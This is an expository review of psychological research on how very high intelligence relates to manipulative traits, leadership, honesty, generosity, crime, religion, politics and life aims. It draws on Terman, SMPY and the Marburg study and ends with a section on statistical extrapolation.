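*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined earlier studies to test whether intelligent people are more likely to have Dark Triad traits because they are better at exploiting others, or whether less intelligent people turn to manipulation to make up for what they lack. The correlations were close to zero, which supported neither idea. A later meta-analysis, *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues, 2019), found a correlation of about −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy.

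At that correlation, people at the 1-in-10,000 level of ability would average about 0.26 SDs below the mean in psychopathy, if the relation stayed linear that far out. This difference is small enough that the two distributions would overlap almost completely. But the underlying studies contain very few profoundly gifted people, and many rely on people to report their own callousness or dishonesty in questionnaires. A clever manipulator would have the motive and the ability to give reassuring answers, which could hide a positive correlation. These studies are decent evidence against a strong link between ordinary differences in intelligence and a manipulative personality, but weak evidence about exceptional people.

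This evidence doesn't show whether profoundly gifted people want power more or less than others do, because the studies that cover them lack a comparison with ordinary people, and hardly any of them appear in studies of the general population. SMPY does show that very able people differ a good deal in how much they care about influence, and that many of those who go into science care more about finding things out than about influence.

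### Whether very intelligent leaders lead well

Intelligence helps leaders only a little on average. In *Intelligence and Leadership*, Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004) combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership after correcting for restriction of range. This figure pools studies of who becomes a leader with studies of how well leaders perform.

An average correlation can hide a curved relationship. In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) tested a theory that leaders can be too intelligent for the people they lead. Very intelligent leaders may propose solutions that others find hard to follow, or explain them in language that puts people off. Simonton had predicted from this theory that the ideal leader's IQ would be about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average, or 118 for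 a group with an average IQ of 100.

The researchers gave a short intelligence test to 379 middle managers in multinational companies and asked people who worked with them to rate how they led. After allowing for differences in personality, age, sex, company and country, the researchers found that ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then declined, close to what the theory had predicted.

The ratings reflect how managers come across, and the researchers did not measure how well their companies or teams performed. A manager who makes the right decision but explains it badly would get a poor rating. The downward part of the curve also depends on the minority of managers with the highest intelligence scores. A sample of 379 managers would probably include no more than one person at the 1-in-10,000 level, so the study doesn't show how profoundly gifted leaders do.

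Under the theory, the ideal IQ for a leader depends on the group's average, so it isn't 120 everywhere. In a research institute where the average is 130, the same rule would put the best-rated leader's IQ at 148. Profoundly gifted people may therefore lead other very able people well and still struggle to win over a general electorate. That would fit SMPY's table, in which they do best in universities, but a preference for academic work would fit it too.

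Good ratings from colleagues also don't measure what a leader uses power for. A manager can inspire a team to mislead its customers, and a dictator can be an excellent organizer. The studies of leadership moderately support the idea that intelligence makes leaders more effective within the ordinary range, and there is some evidence that it can make them less persuasive above that range. They don't show whether the most intelligent leaders use power more wisely or for better ends.

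## Helping, honesty and crime

How leaders use power depends partly on how much they care about other people, which ability tests don't measure. Psychologists use the term prosociality for acting in ways that benefit others, whatever the motive. One person may help a neighbor out of concern. A shopkeeper may treat customers fairly so that they come back, which is an example of strategic cooperation, or cooperating for one's own long-term benefit. A driver may stop at a red light out of habit or fear of a fine. A chemist who develops a drug mainly for the salary may save thousands of lives.

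Fair dealing, obedience and useful work are therefore not evidence of care. The difference shows when circumstances change. The shopkeeper may overcharge a tourist who will never return, but someone who cares about the tourist has a reason not to.

### Terman's tests of honesty

In the early 1920s, Terman's team gave seven character tests to 532 gifted children and 533 unselected children. Three of the tests measured honest behavior. In the first, children ticked the books they had read on a list of 50 titles, 20 of which did not exist. In the second, they said whether they knew the answers to 80 questions, and much later in the session had to answer them. In the third, they shut their eyes and tried to put crosses inside printed circles and trace a path through mazes. Hardly anyone can do this without peeking, so a child who did well had probably cheated.

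The other tests asked about favorite kinds of books, preferred kinds of friends, attitudes to things such as the police, and emotional stability. The table shows the percentage of gifted children aged 10 to 14 who did at least as well as the average unselected child. If the two groups had been alike, the figures would have been about 50 percent.

| Test | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Not claiming to have read invented books | 57 | 59 |
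| Not overstating knowledge | 63 | 73 |
| Not cheating | 68 | 61 |
| Book preferences | 74 | 76 |
| Preferences in friends | 77 | 81 |
| Social attitudes | 86 | 83 |
| Emotional stability | 67 | 75 |
| **Total score** | **86** | **84** |

The gifted children's total scores were about one standard deviation above the others'. But the biggest differences were on preferences and attitudes, where a clever child can often guess which answer adults would like. In response to this problem, Terman and Oden pointed out that when a researcher questioned 13-year-old boys after similar tests, fewer than 5 percent had guessed the tests' purpose. Those boys were not a gifted group, though, so more of Terman's children may have guessed it.

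On the three tests of behavior, the gifted children's advantage was only about 0.2 to 0.6 standard deviations. Part of that may come from how the book list was scored, which was by the ratio of invented titles ticked to real ones. A child who ticked two invented books and 20 real ones would score 0.1, while one who ticked two invented and five real would score 0.4, although both had told the same number of lies. Gifted children read more, so this method favored them. The cheating test doesn't have this flaw and is better evidence that they were somewhat more honest. But the gifted children came from more comfortable homes than the unselected children, so upbringing could explain the difference.

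Teachers also rated the gifted children and 523 of their classmates on 25 traits. For general intelligence, 97 percent of the gifted children were at or above their classmates' average. The figures were 72 percent for conscientiousness and 71 percent for truthfulness, but only 58 percent for sympathy and 55 percent for generosity. Teachers who admire a pupil tend to rate that pupil highly on everything, which could easily explain the small advantage in generosity. The teachers also felt less certain about their ratings of sympathy and generosity than about most others. Terman's data therefore provide moderate evidence that bright children from good homes keep rules better than average, but little evidence that they care more about other people.

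### Volunteering in adult life

Volunteers give up time for others, although some do it for company or to improve their résumés. *Women's Community Service 1940-1960* (Johnson, Foley and Elder, 2004) followed the women in Terman's sample over twenty years. The women moved in and out of community service, and were most likely to take part, and to lead, in midlife. Changes in their resources largely explained this pattern. A volunteering rate therefore partly measures who has the resources to volunteer, and a low rate doesn't necessarily show a lack of goodwill.

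The data on Terman's participants in old age are less useful for this question. Holahan and Chapman studied 242 of them at about age 80, but their measure of activity combined social service with intellectual and cultural pursuits.

*Contributions of Gifted Individuals in Enhancing Their Communities*, which McCabe, Kell and colleagues presented at a conference in 2018, covered more than 2,000 SMPY participants aged about 50. Around 75 percent of the women and 63 percent of the men volunteered, compared with 39 percent of women and 29 percent of men in a national survey. The rates were similar in all three cohorts selected in childhood, from the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 10,000, so there is no sign that extreme ability makes people more or less likely to volunteer.

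Education probably explains some of the gap with the national survey. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found in *Volunteering in the United States, 2013* that about 40 percent of college graduates volunteered, compared with about 17 percent of people who had stopped at high school. Nearly all of SMPY's participants are graduates, so 40 percent is a fairer benchmark, but it still leaves a gap of more than 20 percentage points. People who answer a long survey for a researcher may also be unusually willing to volunteer, and the two surveys may have defined volunteering differently.

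The full analysis of how and why SMPY's participants help their communities might settle some of this, but the paper was still "in preparation" in February 2026 (Lubinski, 2026).

### Questions about helping, and a $20 reward

In SMPY's age-50 questionnaire, participants reported how important it was to them to improve the human condition, and whether they agreed that nobody should go without the necessities of life. Men and women gave similar answers about the human condition, but women felt more strongly about necessities. Like the results on ambition, these compare gifted men with gifted women, not gifted people with others. The items are also ambiguous. Someone who wants to cure malaria could be motivated by helping people or by becoming famous, and people can agree that nobody should go hungry without doing anything about it.

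Participants who completed the survey could take a $20 Amazon gift card or donate the money to a scholarship fund that helped gifted children from poor families attend summer programs. In 2012–13, 66 percent of the first two cohorts donated. In 2017–18, about 70 percent of both the profoundly gifted and the elite graduate students did.

This is weak evidence of generosity. For the median man in the first cohort, $20 was about 20 minutes' pay. The money also went to children much like the participants had once been, and many participants had benefited from similar programs. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females four decades later* interpreted the donations more modestly, as a sign that participants thought such programs worthwhile. The researchers didn't offer the same choice to people of average ability, who might have donated just as often.

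Some participants may not have wanted the card. In *Leaving Money on the Table*, Alston, Deryugina and Shurchkov (2025) let people who completed a survey choose between a guaranteed gift card, a one-in-twenty chance of a $100 card, and no payment. More than twice as many people chose the lottery as the guaranteed card, even though the two were worth the same on average and most people dislike risk. The researchers suspect that the hassle of claiming and using a small gift card put people off. If so, participants who donated $20 may have done so partly to avoid that hassle.

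### Intelligence in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The longitudinal studies contain little evidence about motives, so experiments on ordinary adults are more informative. Many use a game called the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each player earns 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns 12 and the defector earns 50. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, so two selfish players who meet only once will both defect and earn 25 each.

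Repetition changes the incentives because players can punish each other later. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ, and your partner cooperates until you defect and then defects for the rest of the game. You can expect to earn a total of 48 ÷ (1 − δ) points if you always cooperate and 50 + 25δ ÷ (1 − δ) if you always defect. When δ is 0.75, the totals are 192 and 125, so a completely selfish player should cooperate. When δ is 0.5, they are 96 and 75, so the advantage of cooperating shrinks from 67 points to 21.

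In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos tested whether intelligence affects how people play repeated games. They used a test of abstract reasoning to sort participants into higher- and lower-scoring groups, then had them play many repeated games within their own group. When there was a 75 percent chance of another round after each one, the two kinds of group cooperated at similar rates at first. Cooperation then became almost universal in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones.

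When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50 percent, the difference between the groups disappeared. If the higher scorers had cooperated because they cared more about their partners, they should have cooperated more in these shorter games too. More likely, they were better at seeing that a small gain now would lead to a larger loss later, and at sticking to a plan that avoided it. The researchers also compared groups that differed in agreeableness, a personality trait much closer to kindness. The more agreeable groups cooperated more, but only for a while.

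So the experiment supports the idea that the higher scorers cooperated strategically, and gives no sign that they cared more about others. It also doesn't suggest that the lower scorers were less kind, because they started out just as cooperative. The higher scorers were only the upper part of an ordinary sample of volunteers, and few if any would have been profoundly gifted.

Jones (2008) found a similar pattern in *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?*, which compared experiments at different American universities. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average SAT score. Universities also differ in other ways, such as how well students know each other, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that sorts people by their own scores.

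Some evidence doesn't fit a purely selfish explanation. In *Cognitive Skills Affect Economic Preferences, Strategic Behavior, and Job Attachment*, Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009) had about 1,000 trainee truck drivers play a version of the game in which one player responds to the other's move. They played only once, so the second player had nothing to gain from cooperating. Yet second players with higher test scores adjusted their response more strongly to what the first had done. This looks like a taste for fairness, or at least for repaying people in kind, though that includes repaying bad treatment.

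### Ability and giving money away

In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger. The stranger can't respond, so there is almost no room for strategy. Chen, Chiu and colleagues (2013), in *Too Smart to Be Selfish?*, found that students with higher SAT mathematics scores gave more, but students with better college grades gave less. These results don't fit a simple claim that cleverer people are more generous.

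A much larger survey does show a positive relation. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) asked 80,000 people in 76 countries how willing they were to give to good causes and how much of an unexpected windfall they would donate. People who thought they were good at mathematics tended to give more generous answers. However, the donations were hypothetical and the mathematical ability was self-rated, so some of the correlation could come from people who like to think well of themselves.

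Intelligent people can also be selfish in a calculated way. In *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2014), Yamagishi, Li and colleagues had 446 residents of wealthy Tokyo suburbs play several games for money. Thirty-one of them, or 7 percent, kept everything whenever they could. These people had high IQs and tended to think decisions through. Another 39 were nearly as selfish but seemed to act on impulse.

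These results fit the near-zero correlations between intelligence and the dark triad. More able people may be slightly more generous on average, but ability seems to make people better at pursuing whatever they already want, even when they want to keep all the money.

### Arrests and convictions

Few of Terman's participants got into serious trouble. By the 1940s, Terman and Oden knew of four men who had been in a reformatory or prison. Three were juveniles at the time and later settled down. The fourth had forged checks to cover his gambling debts, and he edited the prison's publication. About 0.7 percent of the participants had appeared before a juvenile court, compared with an estimated 1.2 percent of all young Americans.

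In a sample of this size, that is the difference between about 11 people and about 18. The comparison is also unfair, because the national figure includes many children from poor neighborhoods, whom the police watched more closely.

Official records also miss offenses, and they may miss more of those committed by able people. One of Terman's boys stole equipment for his scientific experiments. The police who arrested him were so impressed by his ability that they gave him a job. Terman and Oden also mention two or three dozen minor cases that ended with dropped charges, a fine or probation.

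National registers allow much larger comparisons. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) linked scores on the Swedish army's ability test to criminal records for 700,514 men. Men with higher scores were less likely to have been convicted of a violent crime. Adjusting for the income and status of their childhood families barely changed the result.

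But measures of income and status don't capture everything about a family, so the researchers also compared brothers. Among full brothers, the one with the higher score was still less likely to have a violent conviction, but the association was only about half as strong as among men in general. Errors in the ability test could explain part of this drop, but not all. So things that brothers share, such as their parents' behavior, their neighborhood or many of their genes, seem to explain a good part of the link between ability and violence.

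The pattern at the highest scores is less certain. In *Intelligence and Criminal Behavior in a Total Birth Cohort*, Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues (2015) studied 21,513 Finnish men born in 1987. Offending mostly fell in a straight line as scores rose, with some signs of a curve at the very lowest and very highest scores. A sample of that size would include about two men from the top 1 in 10,000. The Swedish sample would include about 70, but the army's nine-point scale can't separate them from men who were merely bright. Neither study can show whether offending keeps falling, levels off or rises among the profoundly gifted.

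If very able offenders were half as likely to be caught as others, they would have half as many convictions for the same number of crimes. In *IQ and Delinquency* (1988), Moffitt and Silva tested whether detection differed by IQ among young people in New Zealand. They compared those with police records to those who admitted similar offenses but had never come to the attention of the police. The two groups had similar average IQs, both lower than that of young people who had not offended. So differences in detection don't explain the ordinary link between low IQ and delinquency. They could still matter for adult fraud or embezzlement, which take more planning than car theft.

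Income also affects the results. Able people tend to earn more, so they have less reason to rob a shop and more to lose from a conviction. If this is why they commit fewer crimes, ability does reduce crime in a country with good jobs and working courts, but by making crime less worthwhile for able people rather than by making them care more about victims.

### Oleson's high-IQ offenders

The criminologist James Oleson asked very able people about their offenses instead of relying on court records. In *Criminal Genius* (2016), he compared 465 people with an average IQ of about 149 to 756 others whose average was about 115. They answered an anonymous questionnaire about 72 offenses, from trivial ones to homicide, and Oleson interviewed 44 of them. The high-IQ group reported at least as much offending as the comparison group on many of the offenses.

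This finding and those of the register studies can both be right, although they seem to conflict. The comparison group was about one standard deviation above the population average, and much of the decline in offending occurs below that level. Oleson also found many of his participants through a society for people with very high IQs. Most people who qualify for such societies never join, and members may be lonelier, more rebellious or more inclined to answer surveys than other able people. Some of the high-IQ participants may have exaggerated for fun, and the comparison group may have been less frank.

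Oleson's study is therefore good evidence that some people with very high IQs commit crimes, including some that never reach a court, but it is not a reliable basis for comparing their crime rate with other people's.

### Theodore Kaczynski

Theodore Kaczynski is a strong counterexample to the idea that great intelligence makes people decent. He scored 167 on a childhood IQ test, entered Harvard at 16, earned a doctorate in mathematics and became an assistant professor at Berkeley. He resigned in 1969 and later moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he mailed or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. The police caught him only after his brother recognized the ideas and phrasing in his essay, which newspapers had published at his demand.

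Kaczynski's childhood score was probably a ratio IQ, so it doesn't correspond to a particular rank. When the psychiatrist Sally Johnson examined him for the court in 1998, he scored 136 on a modern test, which is in the top 1 percent but well short of the top 1 in 10,000. Prison, age and stress may have lowered the score, and regression to the mean alone could explain much of the drop.

Kaczynski claimed to be fighting for human freedom against industrial technology, but in a 1971 journal entry he had given personal revenge as his motive. Whatever his motive, his case refutes the claim that anyone of his ability will see that it is wrong to kill strangers. Defenders of a weaker claim could reply that he was mentally ill. Johnson provisionally diagnosed him with paranoid schizophrenia, a diagnosis he rejected. If it is right, his case shows only that high intelligence doesn't prevent an ill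 person from killing, but that still refutes the idea that intelligence guarantees good behavior.

One case can't show how often exceptionally gifted people commit murder. While Kaczynski was active, about 20,000 people were murdered in the United States each year. If people in the top 1 in 10,000 for ability had killed at the same rate as everyone else, they would have committed about two of those murders a year, or roughly 34 over 17 years. Kaczynski killed three people. Even if he belonged to that group, its murder rate could have been far below the average or above it, because the police don't give murderers IQ tests and nobody has counted any other murders by its members.

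## Religion, politics and the aims people live by

Theodore Kaczynski wanted to bring down industrial society, an aim very few people share. If great intelligence tended to give people strange aims, violent or harmless, studies of gifted people's beliefs and goals should show it.

A group can be unconventional in two ways. Its average can differ from the population's, or its members can vary more, so that more of them are far from the average in either direction. A study can easily detect one and miss the other. Suppose gifted people's views had the same average as everyone else's but a standard deviation 20 percent larger. Comparing the averages would show no difference, yet views more than three of the general population's standard deviations from the average would be 4.6 times as common among the gifted.

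It also matters whether people differ in what they believe to be true or in what they want for its own sake, which philosophers call a final aim. Two parents may both want their child to recover but disagree about whether prayer helps. Better reasoning can change a belief about prayer, but it is much less clear whether it can change the wish for the child to recover. Most questionnaires mix beliefs and aims.

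### Religion

Terman's questionnaires repeatedly included questions about religion. In *The Varieties of Religious Development in Adulthood* (2005), McCullough, Enders and colleagues used the answers to trace participants' religiousness from age 27 to 80 and found three typical paths. The largest group, 41 percent, had very little religion as young adults and even less as they aged. Another 40 percent became more religious until midlife and then less so. The remaining 19 percent were highly religious as young adults and became more so.

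The statistical model behind these figures fits a small number of typical paths, so the boundaries between the groups are partly artificial. The variety is still striking in a sample chosen for high IQ. It is harder to say whether 41 percent is an unusually large share without a comparison group.

Studies that cover the whole range of ability show more clearly how intelligence and religiosity are related on average. *Meta-analyzing intelligence and religiosity associations* (Dürlinger and Pietschnig, 2022) combined 105 samples with a total of 201,457 people and found an average correlation of −0.14. The most recent analysis, *The negative intelligence-religiosity link may be differentiated according to cognitive test g-loadings* (Dürlinger and Pietschnig, 2026), covered 126 samples and found the same correlation.

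More intelligent people are a little less religious on average. If the relation stayed linear at the extreme, people at the 1-in-10,000 level of intelligence would average about half an SD below the mean in religiosity. About 30 percent of them would still be more religious than the average person. Hollingworth's Child E, who became an Episcopal priest and church historian, may have been one of them.

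The correlation also varies widely between studies. Based on the variation in the 2026 analysis, the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.38 to +0.11. Most of the samples are Western, so it is risky to assume that −0.14 holds everywhere.

The correlation between test scores and religiosity also depends on which beliefs or practices researchers ask about. In a survey of Americans born in the early 1980s, Dürlinger and Pietschnig found that test scores had an average correlation of −0.06 with religious beliefs and almost zero with praying more than once a day. The most consistent negative correlations were with the view that people should obey religious teachings exactly as written. Someone who rejects that view may still pray, go to church and try to live by the standards of their faith.

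Dürlinger and Pietschnig discuss three possible explanations for the overall link. Intelligent people may rely more on analytic thinking, which tends to go with less religious belief. Their own abilities may give them some of the sense of control that others get from religion. Or they may be less inclined to adopt the beliefs of the people around them. This third explanation predicts that the link would weaken or even reverse in a society where most people are atheists. None of the three requires intelligent people to have different final aims.

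SMPY's elite graduate students ranked religion low among their values, but the Study of Values can't show how devout they were compared with other people. They had also chosen careers in science, so their scores are weak evidence about gifted people who became lawyers or musicians.

### Politics and the Marburg project

The Marburg Giftedness Project has the comparison group that Terman and SMPY lacked. In the 1987–88 school year, its researchers gave three intelligence tests to 7,023 third-graders from 390 classes across West Germany. They then chose 151 children with IQs of 130 or more and 136 with average scores, matched as closely as possible on family status, school and sex. Because the researchers did not rely on teachers to nominate children or on parents to volunteer them, the gifted group could include bright children nobody had noticed.

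Six years later the researchers tested both groups again. Of the 151 gifted children, 107 scored at least 125 and stayed in the gifted group. Requiring two high scores removes many of the children who were lucky the first time. The researchers then chose 107 of the average pupils for comparison. They told nobody the children's scores or groups, so unlike Terman's participants, these children did not grow up knowing that a psychologist thought them gifted.

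Krolo, Sparfeldt and Rost, in *Exploring exceptional minds*, report what both groups thought about politics at about 43. Between December 2022 and July 2023, 87 of the gifted and 71 of the others answered a mailed questionnaire. They placed themselves on a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right) and rated their agreement with statements covering four outlooks:

- economic libertarianism, which favors free markets and accepts inequality based on merit
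- conservatism, which stresses shared culture, tradition and order
- socialism, which seeks equal outcomes and an end to exploitation
- liberalism, which puts personal freedom first as long as nobody else is harmed

On the left-right scale, the gifted averaged 4.40 and the comparison group 4.84, which was not a statistically significant difference. Petrova (2026), in *High IQ men tend to be less conservative than their average peers*, took this to mean that the two groups largely share the same political outlook. The data are too limited to establish that, because they are compatible with gifted people being anywhere from almost a full point further left to very slightly further right. In an additional analysis, the data favored "no difference" over "some difference" by only about 1.5 to 1. The gap of 0.27 SDs is also about what earlier research would predict, since Krolo and colleagues cite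 a meta-analysis that found a correlation of −0.20 between intelligence and right-wing views.

The groups did not differ significantly overall on the four outlooks either, and their averages on economic libertarianism were identical. But the results for conservatism differed by sex. Gifted men averaged 2.45 on its five-point scale, compared with 2.93 for men in the comparison group, a gap of 0.66 SDs. Gifted women scored slightly higher than the other women, at 2.67 compared with 2.48, but this difference was not statistically significant.

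The men in the comparison group stand out, while the other three groups are close together. Krolo and colleagues suggest that these men rely more on traditional perspectives and that gifted men are more open to complex ideas, but that doesn't explain why the two groups of women differ so little. The comparison group included only 36 men, and a third of its original members did not reply, compared with a fifth of the gifted. Another study should confirm the result before anyone relies heavily on it.

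Saarland University (2026), which now runs the project, announced that high intelligence does not necessarily lead to radical political positions. The standard deviations are better evidence for this than the average, because a group split evenly between revolutionaries and reactionaries would also average near the center. They were 1.62 for the gifted, 1.64 for the comparison group and 1.61 in a large national survey from 2014. On each of the four outlooks, the views of the gifted varied slightly less than those of the others.

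These figures count against two opposite theories that Krolo and colleagues discuss. According to the first, intelligent people avoid extreme positions because they find them too simple, so their views should vary less than other people's. The second holds that their views should vary more, because they are more willing and able to defend unpopular opinions. The margin of error for the gifted group's SD is about 15 percent either way, so a small difference could exist, but probably not one as large as 20 percent. The question is still open, because an earlier study by Lin and Bates found that more intelligent people in Britain had economic views further from the mainstream.

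A left-right scale also doesn't fit some unusual views. Kaczynski despised the left and wanted to end modern industry, and it isn't obvious where he belongs on the scale. The scale doesn't separate aims from beliefs either. Two people who both want fewer poor families may put themselves on opposite sides because they disagree about what a higher minimum wage would do.

Terman asked similar questions much earlier, in 1940 and 1950, when his participants rated themselves on a scale from radical to conservative. Most placed themselves toward the middle. But people tend to judge how radical they are by comparison with their friends, and Terman's participants mostly had educated, middle-class friends. The Marburg results are stronger because they include average pupils from similar backgrounds. Neither study covers extreme intelligence, though. The gifted Marburg group had an average IQ of 136,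 and a sample of 7,023 children would on average include fewer than one from the top 1 in 10,000.

### What makes life worth living

SMPY researchers asked profoundly gifted people about their aims more directly in an age-50 survey, which included the open question "What makes your life worth living?" Two judges read each answer and noted whether it mentioned work, family, both or something else. They agreed on 89 percent of the answers, and the researchers settled the rest by majority vote. The table shows the percentage of each group that named family or work. Anyone who named both counts in both columns.

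| Group | Men: family | Men: work | Women: family | Women: work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 60 | 12 | 69 | 14 |
| Top 1 in 200 | 60 | 20 | 66 | 18 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 68 | 18 | 75 | 25 |
| Elite graduate students | 65 | 21 | 74 | 23 |

The profoundly gifted named family at least as often as the less selective cohorts did. They named work somewhat more often than the top 1 in 100 did, but every group named family far more often. When the Pew Research Center asked a broad sample of Americans in 2017 what gives their lives meaning, 69 percent mentioned family and 34 percent mentioned a job or career. By that comparison, the profoundly gifted gave very ordinary answers, though small gaps between the two surveys mean nothing because the questions and coding differed.

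The answers that mentioned neither family nor work could include unusual aims. The coding would put a man whose main aim was to prove the Riemann hypothesis as a hobby in the same category as one who lived for his friends or his church. If extreme ability produced strange aims, this category should be larger among the profoundly gifted, but among men it was smaller. Asked what mattered most for fulfillment in life, between 32 and 51 percent of the profoundly gifted men named neither family nor work, compared with 57 to 67 percent of the men in the top 1 in 100. These are ranges because the exact figures depend on how many people named both. For women, the corresponding ranges overlap, at 34 to 56 percent and 52 to 63 percent.

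A third question, about what participants were most proud of, gave less consistent results. Among profoundly gifted women, 49 percent put family first and 37 percent put work first, while among women in the top 1 in 100, 84 percent named family and 36 percent named work. The large gap on family may reflect a difference in how the two surveys counted double answers, since the percentages for the two older cohorts add up to well over 100 and those for the two more recent ones don't. The sample of profoundly gifted women was also small, at 71.

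People may say "my children" because it is the expected answer. How they spend their time is a partial check. The profoundly gifted men estimated that, over the previous 15 years, they had spent an average of 48 hours a week on their careers and 34 on family and the household. The women estimated 44 and 41. The men's hours don't contradict their answers, because people often work long hours to support a family. But many of the men may also have found it hard to put family first in practice.

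### The spread of interests

People who give family as their answer can still differ widely in what they enjoy. SMPY's researchers report that gifted people's patterns of abilities and interests are as diverse as those of other people, so selecting children for high test scores evidently does little to make them alike in other ways.

Even children chosen for mathematical talent don't all grow up wanting to be scientists. *Men and Women at Promise for Scientific Excellence* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2001) describes 162 members of the top 1-in-200 cohort who took an interest inventory at about 28. On its "investigative" scale, which covers science and research, 33 percent of the men and 21 percent of the women scored 60 or more. The scale has a mean of 50 and an SD of 10, so about 16 percent of people in general would score that high. The gifted were more drawn to research on average,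 but most scored within the ordinary range.

People of similar ability also differ in how much they care about a career. In high school, SMPY's graduate students had slightly lower average scores on the mathematical SAT than this cohort (718 against 747 for men, and 701 against 705 for women). Yet as young adults, the graduate students placed more importance on having a full-time career, by 0.53 standard deviations among men and 0.73 among women. The difference probably reflects who chooses to enter a demanding doctoral program.

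Some of this variation also appears in the general population. Women are on average more interested than men in working with people and living things, and men in working with machines and other objects. The same difference appears among the gifted, where women with research grants more often got them from the National Institutes of Health, and men from the National Science Foundation.

### Hollingworth on isolation

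Leta Hollingworth's work is the usual source for the idea that extremely gifted people live in a world of their own. She thought an IQ between about 125 and 155 was best for getting along in society, because children in that range were clever enough to win others' respect and similar enough to be understood. She wrote that children above about 170 had great difficulty finding companions and often spent their childhoods alone. The twelve children she studied with IQs of 180 or more included a boy, Child D, who invented a country called Borningtown and made up its maps, language and history.

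Rarity and advanced mental age explain much of the isolation. A school with 500 pupils has about a 5 percent chance of including at least one child from the top 1 in 10,000. A six-year-old with a ratio IQ of 180 has a mental age of nearly eleven. Such a child may want to play games with rules too elaborate for other six-year-olds to follow, while the eleven-year-olds who would enjoy those games don't want a six-year-old on the team.

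This kind of loneliness doesn't require unusual values. The child in the example wants what many older children want, a good game and someone to play it with. Hollingworth also saw that gifted children got along much better when they spent time with others like them, which would be surprising if each had private aims that nobody else could share. Even Borningtown was an extreme version of a common childhood game.

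She noticed that the higher a child's IQ, the earlier the child wanted to know how to explain the universe, where people come from and what becomes of them. Many children eventually ask these questions, so this too looks more like early development than a fundamentally different outlook. But a child who asks about death at four, when adults don't expect it and other children aren't interested, may well feel alone with the question.

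Hollingworth's twelve cases can't show how common such isolation is, and SMPY's results at age 50 are more encouraging. The profoundly gifted, like the other SMPY groups, scored in the top quarter of comparison samples on several measures of well-being and life satisfaction. If many of them had been lonely as children, they were not unhappy as a group at 50, though the loneliest may have been less likely to respond.

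### William James Sidis

William James Sidis is the most famous prodigy who seemed to reject ordinary life. His father, a psychologist, had trained him intensively and publicized the results. Sidis entered Harvard in 1909, at 11, and lectured to its mathematical club on four-dimensional bodies. Newspapers followed him from then on. He graduated at 16 and taught mathematics in Texas for less than a year.

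In 1919 the police arrested William James Sidis at a May Day demonstration in Boston that had turned violent. At his trial he declared himself a socialist and an atheist who had opposed the draft. He later took routine office jobs, often operating an adding machine, and left when employers found out who he was. He collected streetcar transfers and in 1926 published a long book about them under a false name. When *The New Yorker* described his lonely life in 1937, he sued for invasion of privacy and lost that claim. He died in 1944, aged 46.

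No record exists of a test behind the IQ of 250 to 300 that people often quote for Sidis. The figure comes from a book published after his death, whose author got it secondhand. Sidis was clearly an extraordinary child, but nobody can say where he would have ranked.

Sidis had an odd hobby, but his larger aims of privacy, undemanding work and a fairer society were ordinary. Many Americans who had not been child prodigies also wanted a fairer society, and more than 900,000 people voted for the Socialist candidate for president in 1920. Reporters had pursued Sidis since childhood, so his wish to be left alone is easy to understand. His life is better evidence of how early fame affects people than of how intelligence affects their values.

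Sidis is also famous because his life went strangely. Norbert Wiener, another prodigy who was at Harvard at the same time, earned a doctorate at 18, became a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, married and had two daughters. Wiener's personal life attracts much less attention, so anyone who judges prodigies by the stories people retell will overestimate how many lived like Sidis.

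### Why the answers are so ordinary

Profoundly gifted people have much in common with everyone else, despite their unusual intelligence. They depended on adults as infants, and most grew up to want friends, partners and children. These desires are far older than mathematics or philosophy, and a talent for reasoning gives people no obvious reason to abandon them. That would explain why family comes first by a wide margin in all four SMPY groups, among both men and women and across generations that grew up with different ideas about women's careers.

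Culture probably explains more about people's religion and politics than intelligence does. The link between intelligence and religiosity varies widely between studies, which suggests it depends partly on what the people around someone believe. Krolo and colleagues suggest that Germany's broad agreement on a market economy with a strong welfare state may have pulled people of all ability levels toward the political center. They can't test this with participants from a single country, but it fits the small differences they found.

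These studies cannot show how much of the result comes from human drives and how much from culture, because every participant had both. SMPY's participants grew up in the United States, where "my family" is a common and approved answer to a question about the meaning of life. Researchers would need to ask profoundly gifted people in very different societies the same question to learn how much American culture contributed to the 68 and 75 percent figures.

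## How far a pattern among gifted people can be extended

Psychologists have never studied a group of people more able than the profoundly gifted, so any claim about minds above that level is an extrapolation. The risk of error depends on the strength of the correlation, the size of the sample and how closely the new cases resemble the old ones.

### Predicting one trait from another

Suppose that ability and some outcome are jointly normal, meaning that both follow the normal curve and the relation between them is a straight line. If they correlate at r, then for people who are x SDs above average in ability:

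expected outcome = r × x

SD of individual outcomes around that value = √(1 − r²)

If ability and an outcome correlate at 0.3, people in the top 1 in 10,000 for ability (+3.72 SDs) should average about +1.1 SDs on the outcome (0.3 × 3.72). Individuals would vary around that average with an SD of 0.95, almost as much as people in general. About two thirds would fall between +0.2 and +2.1 SDs, and 12 percent would be below the population average. Only about 1 in 300 would reach the top 1 in 10,000 on the outcome, though that is about thirty times the rate in the general population.

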